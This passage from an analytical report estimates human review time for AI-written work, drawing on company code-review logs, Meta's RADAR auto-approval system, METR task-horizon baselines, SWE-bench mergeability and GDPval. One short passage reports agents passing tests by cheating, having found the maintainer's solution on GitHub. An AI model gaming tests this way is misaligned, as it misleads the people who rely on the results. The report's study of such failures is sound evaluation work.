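We can combine these shares with the growth in volume to estimate the change per reviewer. The number of pull requests with a written comment grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39). Because there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, the number per reviewer grew by only about 10%. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing, grew by a factor of 3.1 overall and about 2.1 per reviewer.

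The company's records are consistent with this estimate. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews that led to a comment, and they approved the additional changes without one.

The company's records don't show how much time reviewers spent. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or it may take one click. Suppose, with invented times, that a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of three commented reviews a month and that her silent approvals rise from four to eight. If each silent approval takes 20 minutes, her monthly review time rises by 47%, from 170 minutes to 250. If each takes one minute, it rises by only 4%, from 94 minutes to 98.

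### Why AI-written changes took longer

After the June 2025 announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging. This figure compares pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusts for the number of lines and files, so it isn't explained by AI-written changes being longer (a median of 66 lines against 41). The wait for the first human review was also about 15% longer.

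The AI-written changes attracted about 9% more comments from people but didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes, not that developers had more to correct. They may be right, because reviewers may have more questions about code the developer didn't write, and the developer may need longer to answer them.

Another possible explanation is that the authors were busier. The period from first review to merging includes time spent waiting for the author to reply. After an AI-written change, authors opened another pull request with a new feature in the same repository within a week about 5 percentage points more often than after other changes. An author with several changes under way may take longer to return to each one. The 20% is elapsed time, so we can't convert it into extra minutes of reading.

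The comparison is also observational. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and these may have differed from the others in ways that the number of lines and files doesn't capture. Late in the study, however, the company began to approve some changes automatically. This shortened many reviews, and He and colleagues believe that it made their estimate too low.

Average times for the whole company would have been misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging. This figure fell in early 2026 because a growing share of changes merged without a written review comment, not because reviewers had become faster. Among changes that did receive one, the corresponding figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

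### What the revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when a developer started using AI. The estimated number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests of all kinds grew by a factor of 1.8. This suggests that lighter review didn't let many more serious defects through, since developers should then have had to undo a larger share of changes.

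He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes soon after a merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than within a week of merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which defects wouldn't explain. After accounting for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, well within what chance could produce.

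The researchers interpret all this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A revert rate misses defects that nobody has noticed, defects that someone repairs without undoing the change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Because reverts come after the changes they undo, a rapid rise in new pull requests temporarily lowers the share of reverts even if the code is no better.

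For the same reasons, the revert rate is a poor substitute for detection yield. It includes some of the serious defects that got past review, but not those that reviewers caught. A flat rate could mean that the AI reviewers replaced the missing human reviews well, or that human reviews had rarely caught the kind of defect that leads to a revert. In the second case, the company lost little by this measure, though it may have lost other benefits of review, such as several people knowing the code.

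### Changes that skip human review at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per diff rose by 105.9% in a year and diffs per developer by 51%. If both figures cover the same diffs, lines per developer grew about 3.1-fold (2.059 × 1.51), compared with about 2.4-fold at the company that He and colleagues studied. Meta attributes more than 80% of its growth to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, but Adams and colleagues don't say by how much.

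Meta's response was RADAR, a system that approves some diffs without a human reviewer. A diff written by an AI agent goes through several checks:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law, and the diff must come from an approved source.
- A machine-learning model ranks diffs by the risk that they will cause a failure in a running service. The diff usually has to be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its source has a good record.
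- A language model reads the code. It must place every change in a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A diff that passes enters the shared code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The limits are stricter for people's own diffs. By default, only the safest 5% can go ahead before a person reviews them, and some of those never need a human review.

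Meta accepts some diffs without having a person or a language model read them. These diffs come from programs that make the same mechanical change in many places without using AI. Engineers can approve each program once and accept every diff it produces, so human review time doesn't grow with the number of diffs.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at a third of the rate of other diffs, and production incidents (failures in running services) occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR deliberately selects safe diffs, so these rates don't show that automated review catches as much as human review. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's risk model with an example in which it flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged diff would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident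 as an unflagged one, before any review. If people then read only the flagged diffs, 40% of the diffs that cause incidents would go through without a human reader.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that diffs reviewed by people take 4.3 times as long to close, which would be a reduction of about 77%. The median time diffs spent waiting for or undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR.

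Both figures are elapsed times. Meta logs how long reviewers spend reading, but the paper doesn't report it, so we don't know how much work RADAR saved them. If people would have approved each of the 331,720 merged diffs after one minute, RADAR saved about 5,500 hours. At 10 minutes each, it saved about 55,000 hours. One minute is quite possible for routine changes, in which case RADAR would free little time for reviewing risky ones.

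### Faster merging in open source

Studies of open-source projects seem to contradict the finding that AI-written changes take longer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests written by AI agents in public GitHub projects merged several times faster than those written by people and attracted less discussion, even per line changed.

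The main reason may be that fewer people looked at the agents' pull requests. The developer who started the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of them. The corresponding share for people's own pull requests was 21.5%. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent changes had no human review, compared with about 14% of people's changes.

Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that people and agents each submit 100 changes, and that every unreviewed change merges after one hour.

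| | Merged without review | Merged after review | Time to merge with review | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's changes | 14 | 86 | 20 h | 20 h |
| Agents' changes | 55 | 45 | 24 h | 1 h |

A reviewed agent change takes 20% longer than a reviewed human change, but the typical agent change merges 20 times as fast as the typical human change, apparently because many agent changes skip human review. This effect was absent at the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, after allowing for author, month and size.

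Other differences probably contribute. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, while studies of open source often compare different people working on different projects. A developer who uses an agent on her own project can merge its changes immediately, but a stranger's contribution may wait for weeks.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent changes without a human review has since fallen to about the level for human-written changes. If missing reviews were the main reason agent changes merged faster, the gap in merge times should have narrowed by early 2026. Checking whether it did would be a good test of this explanation.

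Results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, her approval could count as a review of someone else's work or of her own. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' changes receive independent review more or less often than people's depends only on this choice. Counting her as a reviewer makes sense for measuring active time, since she may well have read the code, but less sense for judging quality, because she can repeat her own misunderstandings, like anyone who reviews their own code.

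Open-source projects for AI research also show signs of less thorough review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading projects produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower for code from accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention, because the rate can fall even when reviewers are just as careful. If routine code doubles the length of a change, a careful reviewer may have no more to say about it, which would halve the rate.

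Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the code they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the team responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. If the team failed, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. The researchers calculate that if a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random is enough to find at least one failure with 99% probability. If 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed.

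At 90 minutes per meeting, the maximum they suggest, 17 audits take about 26 hours and 90 audits take 135, multiplied by the number of people in the room. Preparation is extra and may well take longer than the meetings, because the auditors have to study the code first. The advantage is that the number of audits depends on the failure rate, not on how much code the company produces. The method is designed to detect a widespread loss of understanding, so it wouldn't replace reviewing individual changes.

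Reviews could also become slower as people lose their understanding of the code. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used them to build a theory of how agents affect code review. They propose that people who approve code without reading it closely know less about the program the next time they review a change to it. These reviewers then either need longer or miss more. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is based on what developers write about their work, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on review time.

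### Checking before the pull request

The person who instructs an AI tool often reads the code it writes before any reviewer does. Company review logs leave out this reading time or mix it with the time spent writing. In METR's 2025 trial, one of the few studies to measure it, this reading took up about 9% of the screen-recorded time working with AI.

The review ratio, which is review time divided by the time the task would take without AI, is roughly 0.11. The recorded tasks took about 25% longer with AI, so a task that would take four hours without AI takes five hours with it. Review takes 9% of those five hours, or 27 minutes.

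The figure includes time spent fixing the AI's code, so the ratio for reading alone is lower. But the developers wrote much of the code themselves, so dividing the checking time by only the time needed for the part AI wrote would give a higher ratio.

The ratio also leaves out the reviewer's time. If a colleague then spends 20 minutes reviewing the same change, the total checking time is 47 minutes and the ratio rises to 0.2. Meta's TimeSpent covers only the reviewer's time, and METR's recordings cover only the author's. A company needs both to know how much time it spends checking AI code.

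The 9% figure comes from early 2025, when AI wrote a smaller share of the code. METR's follow-up hasn't produced a reliable newer one, and there seems to be no comparable measurement from 2026.

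## Human completion times in task-horizon studies

Calculating a review ratio requires a completion time, which company logs rarely contain. METR has measured many completion times, though its aim was to describe AI models rather than reviewers. In a *task-horizon study*, researchers time people on a set of tasks and then have a model try the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

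Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. For each model, they fit a formula that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 2 hours and β = 1, a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Any error in t carries over to the horizon.

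The original study used 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time for a person | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps, such as choosing the right file) | 66 | 1 to 30 s | METR employees |
| HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks) | 97 | 1 min to 30 h | outside professionals, or estimates |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 7 | 8 h | a fixed time limit |

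One HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes people about nine minutes. Another is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, which takes eight hours.

### How METR times people

A timed human attempt at a task is a *human baseline*, and METR calls the people who make these attempts baseliners. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who knew their field but not the particular task. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

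HCAST baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for reaching a target score and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR rejected attempts with problems such as use of forbidden AI tools.

In RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the highest score they could, and they could use AI tools. METR assigned each task a length of eight hours and set the passing score at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR therefore chose the eight-hour length, and nobody measured how long people take to reach a given result.

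SWAA tasks are too short for METR's usual set-up, which adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. METR employees instead did them in a web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when they answered. Each task had three or four baselines.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Almost all of those hours come from 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, an average of about 4.5 hours per attempt.

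The researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things such as how to forward a network port. A review ratio for a short task would therefore partly depend on how long its instructions are.

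### Failed attempts and missing times

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For times of two and eight hours, this is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary mean is five. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow time, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the models' success better.

METR does not count failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. It kept 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. If a third person in the example had given up after eight hours, the task's length would still be four hours. If she had continued and finished, the length would have been more than five hours.

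METR left out failed attempts because some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and because the pay encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they could earn more. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably faster than average. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their times for long tasks are too short. When they applied the horizon formula to the baseliners, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

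If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. In the original study, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated times.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. If a task has three successful baselines with independent errors, there should be an 80% chance that their geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.8. A single baseline is therefore not much more reliable than an estimate, but the mean of several baselines is much more reliable.

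### Contractors and maintainers

Completion time also depends on how well someone knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared their times with those of the maintainers, the staff who look after the code. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to merge).

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Score of the contractor's solution |
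|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| Resolve half of a two-part issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They had to learn which tools the project used and sometimes what a statistical term meant. The contractor working on the weighting spent nearly two hours on a solution that still needed changes before it could be merged.

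Four issues are too few for a reliable average, but a difference this large can change whether a review seems worthwhile. If a review takes ten minutes, the review ratio for the issue about comments is 0.11 with the contractor's time and 2 with the maintainer's. A company whose own programmers would otherwise do the work should use the maintainer's time. METR's horizons are mostly based on times from people who, like the contractors, are new to the code, so the horizons overstate how much work a model saves an experienced team.

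Tasks can take people much longer than estimated. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects, sorts issues by how long they should take an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code. METR had contractors do four issues from the "under 15 minutes" category, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### Few measured times above eight hours

By January 2026, the best models could do most of the original tasks, so METR needed longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. Only 5 of the 31 have human baselines, one fewer than before, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

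METR doesn't name those five tasks, but they may well be the RE-Bench tasks, since the new set contains exactly five of those. If they are the same, METR has not measured how long people take to finish any of its tasks of eight hours or more.

The error in the estimates is also hard to judge for tasks this long. METR measured it by comparing estimates with baselines for tasks that had both, and most of those tasks must have been shorter than eight hours.

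METR expects most time estimates for the longest tasks to be too high. An eight-hour task counts among the longest if a researcher estimates it at 32 hours, but not if she estimates it at two. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making measured times too short, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks and task times. It was about 12 hours, the longest of any model when METR did this analysis in March 2026. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. A rough correction for random errors in task length would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on that figure. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench.

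### Inferring human times from model results

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from which models succeed at which tasks. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students. The probability that a model completes a task is

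p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The result is a difficulty score without a unit. To convert it into minutes, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line between b and the logarithm of the human time on METR's original 170 tasks. Each additional point of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. They can then predict a time for any new task that enough models have tried.

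The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's times (R² = 0.81), but its estimates can still be far off because the tasks range from a second to many hours. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to eight hours, a line with the same R² would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on tasks outside METR's collections. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time. However, Cybench records how long it took until someone first solved each problem, not how long a typical expert needs. On SWE-bench Verified, the method's predictions matched the time categories better than predictions from two language models that had read the task descriptions. These categories are also estimates, and METR's contractors often took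 longer than the limit on tasks in the shortest category.

BRIDGE assumes that whatever makes a task harder for models also makes it take people longer, which is true on average but not always. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents and gave the files meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. An estimate of human time based on o1's results would have fallen. Using many models doesn't remove this problem if they have the same strengths.

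The method also needs tasks that some models complete and others don't. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable. The method therefore doesn't work for very long tasks that no model can do yet, which are the ones where human times are most expensive to collect.

With this method, the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubles about every six months. The researchers present this as independent support for METR's trend of about seven months. The model results are partly independent, but the conversion to hours relies on METR's times, so if those were all twice as long as they should be, BRIDGE's would be too.

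### Completion time does not give review time

A task that takes eight hours to do may take minutes or days to check. For the trading program, a script can measure the speed and compare the results with the old version's, perhaps in minutes. Someone who has to be sure that the new code behaves correctly in every case would need to read it. Eight hours of research might produce the 60-claim report from the earlier example, whose 30 sources take more than 12 hours just to read.

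METR's three task collections don't contain review times because a program scores every attempt. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and results that no program can score.

The issues from METR's own repository are an exception, because Kwa and colleagues recorded how long people took to score the solutions as if reviewing pull requests. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution on average and contractors took 8 minutes. The maintainers' scores were also more consistent, with correlations between scorers of 88 to 91% for maintainers and 50 to 60% for contractors. Knowing the project made people 5 to 18 times as fast at writing a solution but only about twice as fast at judging one.

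A review ratio calculated from these times depends heavily on one issue, which took 235 minutes to resolve. Maintainers took an average of 48 minutes across all six issues, and 3.5 minutes is 7% of that. Without the long issue, the average falls to 11 minutes and the ratio rises to about 32%, although the 3.5 minutes still includes scoring that issue.

Most of the solutions were also bad. The average scores imply that at least 80 of the 107 AI attempts received a zero. A maintainer can reject a bad solution as soon as she sees one serious fault, but has to read all of a good one before approving it, so the ratio is probably higher for solutions worth merging.

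Kwa and colleagues kept these times because an AI solution is worth having only if checking it takes less time than writing one. Suppose a reviewer always judges correctly and does the task herself if the AI solution is wrong. If the review ratio is r, the completion time is t and the AI's success rate is p, she spends r × t reviewing and, on average, (1 − p) × t doing the task. The total is less than t only if r is smaller than p. The same condition applies if she keeps requesting new attempts until one is right, provided each attempt has the same chance of success. For tasks as long as the model's 50% horizon, using the model saves her time only if reviewing a solution takes less than half as long as doing the task.

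### Passing tests and passing review

This calculation requires the share of solutions that a reviewer would accept, which can be much lower than the share that passes automated tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two shares on 18 issues from two large open-source projects in its developer trial. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

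METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four needed better tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one was missing part of the core function. The staff estimated that someone would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four. They based this estimate, which METR calls very rough, on a comparison with the human solution.

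If the four are typical, repairs take a third of the 1.3 hours. The maintainer then saves time only if she can review the code in less than the remaining 52 minutes, which may not be enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the human solutions in the earlier comparison averaged over 500 lines. At the 200 lines an hour recommended for inspections, reading 500 lines takes 2.5 hours, nearly twice as long as the maintainers took to resolve an issue. Maintainers almost certainly review faster than that in practice, and much of the code may be tests and documentation that they can skim.

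An agent can also pass tests by cheating, and the test results alone would not show it. In several runs, the agent found the maintainer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs, checked all the others on the same issues by hand, and found a few more cases.

In the larger 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treats this figure as the highest score an AI could expect, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

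The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human code could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be anywhere from 62% to 42%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers' decisions are also partly a matter of taste, since they rejected a third of the changes their projects had once accepted. On average, they still rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable.

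For each pull request, the maintainers recorded how long the review took and estimated how long they would need to write a proper version from scratch. This allows review time to be compared with writing time for the same person and task, though the writing time is a guess. The main results are about the maintainers' decisions rather than these times. The reviews were probably short, because the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, which would take about five minutes to read at 200 lines an hour.

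If a model passes the tests on half of its tasks and maintainers reject half of those solutions, only a quarter of all its solutions are usable without changes. A reviewer who discards the rest saves time only if her review ratio is below 0.25, not 0.5. She can save time at a higher ratio if the faults are quick to repair. The newest model in the study was 2025's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had only one attempt. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would solve many of the problems, but each round of feedback requires another review.

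## GDPval: the same tasks timed for doing and for checking

Automated tests can reject some bad code before anyone reads it, but a legal memo or a sales forecast has no such tests. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers work of this kind and is one of the few sources that give times for both doing a task and checking it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a professional needs 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's attempt at it, which gives a review ratio of 0.27.

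### The tasks and the graders

GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, mechanical engineers and film editors. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and both average times are for those 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In an example from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on GDPval, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written instructions and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to managing reservations.

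OpenAI hired other professionals from the same occupations to grade the models' work. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained the ranking in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

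The professionals who wrote the tasks reported how long the work takes in practice, and others in the same occupation checked and corrected these reports. OpenAI's software logged the grading time. The average of 109 minutes covers only the first time each grader graded a given task, since graders would already know the request and files if they graded it again.

This is probably close to active review time, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the software excluded breaks. A manager reviewing an AI-written report might need less time than a grader, because she usually knows the task and doesn't have to compare two versions or justify her choice in writing. But she might need more, because a grader can tell which of two reports is better without finding every error in either.

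Patwardhan and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so the detection yield is unknown. Inter-rater agreement was 71%, counting a tie from one grader and a win or loss from the other as half an agreement. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The experts' verdicts were therefore not very consistent even after almost two hours of attention, although some of the disagreement must be about style and layout, which graders were free to consider.

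### Three different completion times

The 404 minutes are about 6.7 hours, but a table in the same paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 5 hours and a range from half an hour to 100 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the difference between 6.7 and 9.49 hours.

The 404 minutes may come only from the people who wrote the tasks, while the table averages estimates by several professionals. OpenAI did ask other professionals to rate how long each task would take. But in the later conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they calculated each task's dollar value from the task writer's own time estimate, and the table lists these dollar values next to the 9.49 hours. The average cost of completing a task is $361 in one calculation and $398 in the other, a difference of 10%, while the times differ by 41%, so the two calculations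 probably differ in more than the hours.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of AI systems' work with the energy they use. It relies on new completion times for the same 220 tasks, with annotations by the company Snorkel AI. These times are shorter than both earlier sets, with a median of 2.34 hours compared with OpenAI's five. The review ratio is therefore much less certain than two exact-looking averages suggest. It falls from 0.27 to 0.19 if the completion time is 9.49 hours.

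### How much time a model saves

Patwardhan and colleagues use the averages to estimate how much faster a professional could work with a model. She asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. The speed-up is

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H),

where H is the completion time, M is the time the model takes, R is the review time and w is the share of drafts that are good enough. The denominator is the same expected time as in the earlier calculation for task-horizon studies, plus the time the model takes.

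OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its win rate was 39%. The professional then spends 4.5 minutes waiting, 109 minutes reviewing and, on average, 0.61 × 404 = 246 minutes redoing failed work. The total is 360 minutes, so she works 1.12 times as fast as without AI (404/360). With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, she would have worked at 0.87 times her normal speed.

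She could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. At a win rate of 39%, this takes 1/0.39 = 2.6 attempts on average. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes of waiting and review, so the average total is 291 minutes and the speed-up is 1.39.

The calculation with unlimited retries assumes that a new draft has the same chance of success even after earlier ones have failed, but Zeinali and colleagues' data suggest that a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. They had GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, do every task several times, and an AI judge compared the results with an expert's work. GLM matched or beat the expert on about 58% of the tasks. If attempts were independent, the verdicts on two attempts at the same task would agree 51% of the time, but they agreed on 78% of the tasks. Someone who keeps retrying would therefore spend much of her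 time on a few tasks that the model can't do.

Patwardhan and colleagues make the opposite point, that a professional can improve her request after a failed draft and will review the next draft faster. Both effects are plausible, and the published data don't show which is larger.

The formula for a single attempt has a similar problem because it multiplies two averages. GDPval's win rates are highest for tasks of up to two hours and decline as tasks get longer, so the tasks that have to be redone are longer than average. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the tasks take 100 minutes and have a win rate of 50%, and the other half take 708 minutes and have a win rate of 28%. The average time is still 404 minutes and the average win rate is still 39%. But redoing the failed tasks takes 280 minutes, averaged over all tasks, instead of 246, and the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

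Another assumption, that every draft that loses to an expert's work is unusable, makes the estimate too low. Some losing drafts may be usable as they are or need only a small correction. When OpenAI asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If all the other losing drafts were acceptable, 82% of GPT-5's work would pass, and the speed-up would be 2.2.

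About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for example because the draft insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2% of all GPT-5's drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't include the cost of missing one of these in review. It also leaves out the time spent reviewing a human professional's work, though many employers review that too. If a manager would spend 109 minutes reviewing the task whoever did it, using AI adds no review time.

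### The ceiling that review sets

Even if a model never failed, the professional would still wait 4.5 minutes for a draft and review it for 109, so she could work at most 404/113.5 = 3.56 times as fast as without AI. If the drafts appeared instantly, the limit would be 3.7. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, derives this limit and compares it with Amdahl's law in computing, by which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. GPT-5 by itself was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but that makes little difference if someone has to review each draft for almost two hours.

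Lijo also uses the ceiling to give a range for GPT-5's speed-up. The speed-up is 1.12 if repairing a failed draft takes as long as starting again, and 3.56 if repairs take no time. The true figure should lie between the two if the average times are right.

The uncertainty about completion times matters more than this range suggests. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5 with each of the three sources. Zeinali and colleagues don't give a simple average for the 220 tasks, so the last row multiplies the 404 minutes by the ratio of the two medians, 2.34 to 5.

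| Average completion time | Review ratio | One attempt | Unlimited retries | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 569 min (OpenAI's table) | 0.19 | 1.24 | 1.96 | 5.02 |
| 404 min (OpenAI's speed-up estimate) | 0.27 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 3.56 |
| 189 min (reduced to match the newer times) | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.67 |

If the shortest completion times are right and review takes 109 minutes, GPT-5 would have slowed professionals down. But the graders' times might also have been shorter than 109 minutes if OpenAI had logged them the way the newer study timed its experts. A study would have to time completion and review the same way to compare them properly.

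### Newer models

The win rates and model times behind these estimates are from 2025. In the 2026 poster, the best model matched or beat the experts in roughly 74% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, while the formula Patwardhan and colleagues use defines the win rate as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's. The two may still be comparable, because the news site CoinGeek reported at the time of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 had won or drawn in 38.8% of tasks, almost the same as the 39.0% in the formula.

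With w at 0.74 and the other figures unchanged, the speed-up rises to 1.85 for one attempt and 2.63 with unlimited retries. Review then takes half of the total time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. As models improve, the professional spends less time redoing the models' work, so faster review becomes relatively more valuable.

Newer models may also take longer to produce a draft. Zeinali and colleagues tested five open models, which averaged between 8 and 51 minutes per task. They ran the models on hardware they chose, 20 tasks at a time, so these times aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's. If a model with a win rate of 74% took as long as GLM 5.2, 23 minutes, the speed-up for one attempt would be 1.71 and the ceiling 3.07. If the professional does something else while she waits, M shouldn't count as her time.

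Some experts in the same study did the tasks with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, which allows a rough check on these estimates. They took about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of 1.3, including the time spent writing requests, waiting, reviewing and correcting. However, different people did the tasks with and without AI, and the estimate is imprecise. On the tasks where GLM 5.2 later matched the assisted experts' work, the 95% interval runs from 46% less time with AI to 5% more.

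A speed-up of 1.3 is below what the formula predicts for a win rate of 74%, possibly because the experts used AI to produce better work as well as to save time. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the work of unassisted experts.

### What two averages leave open

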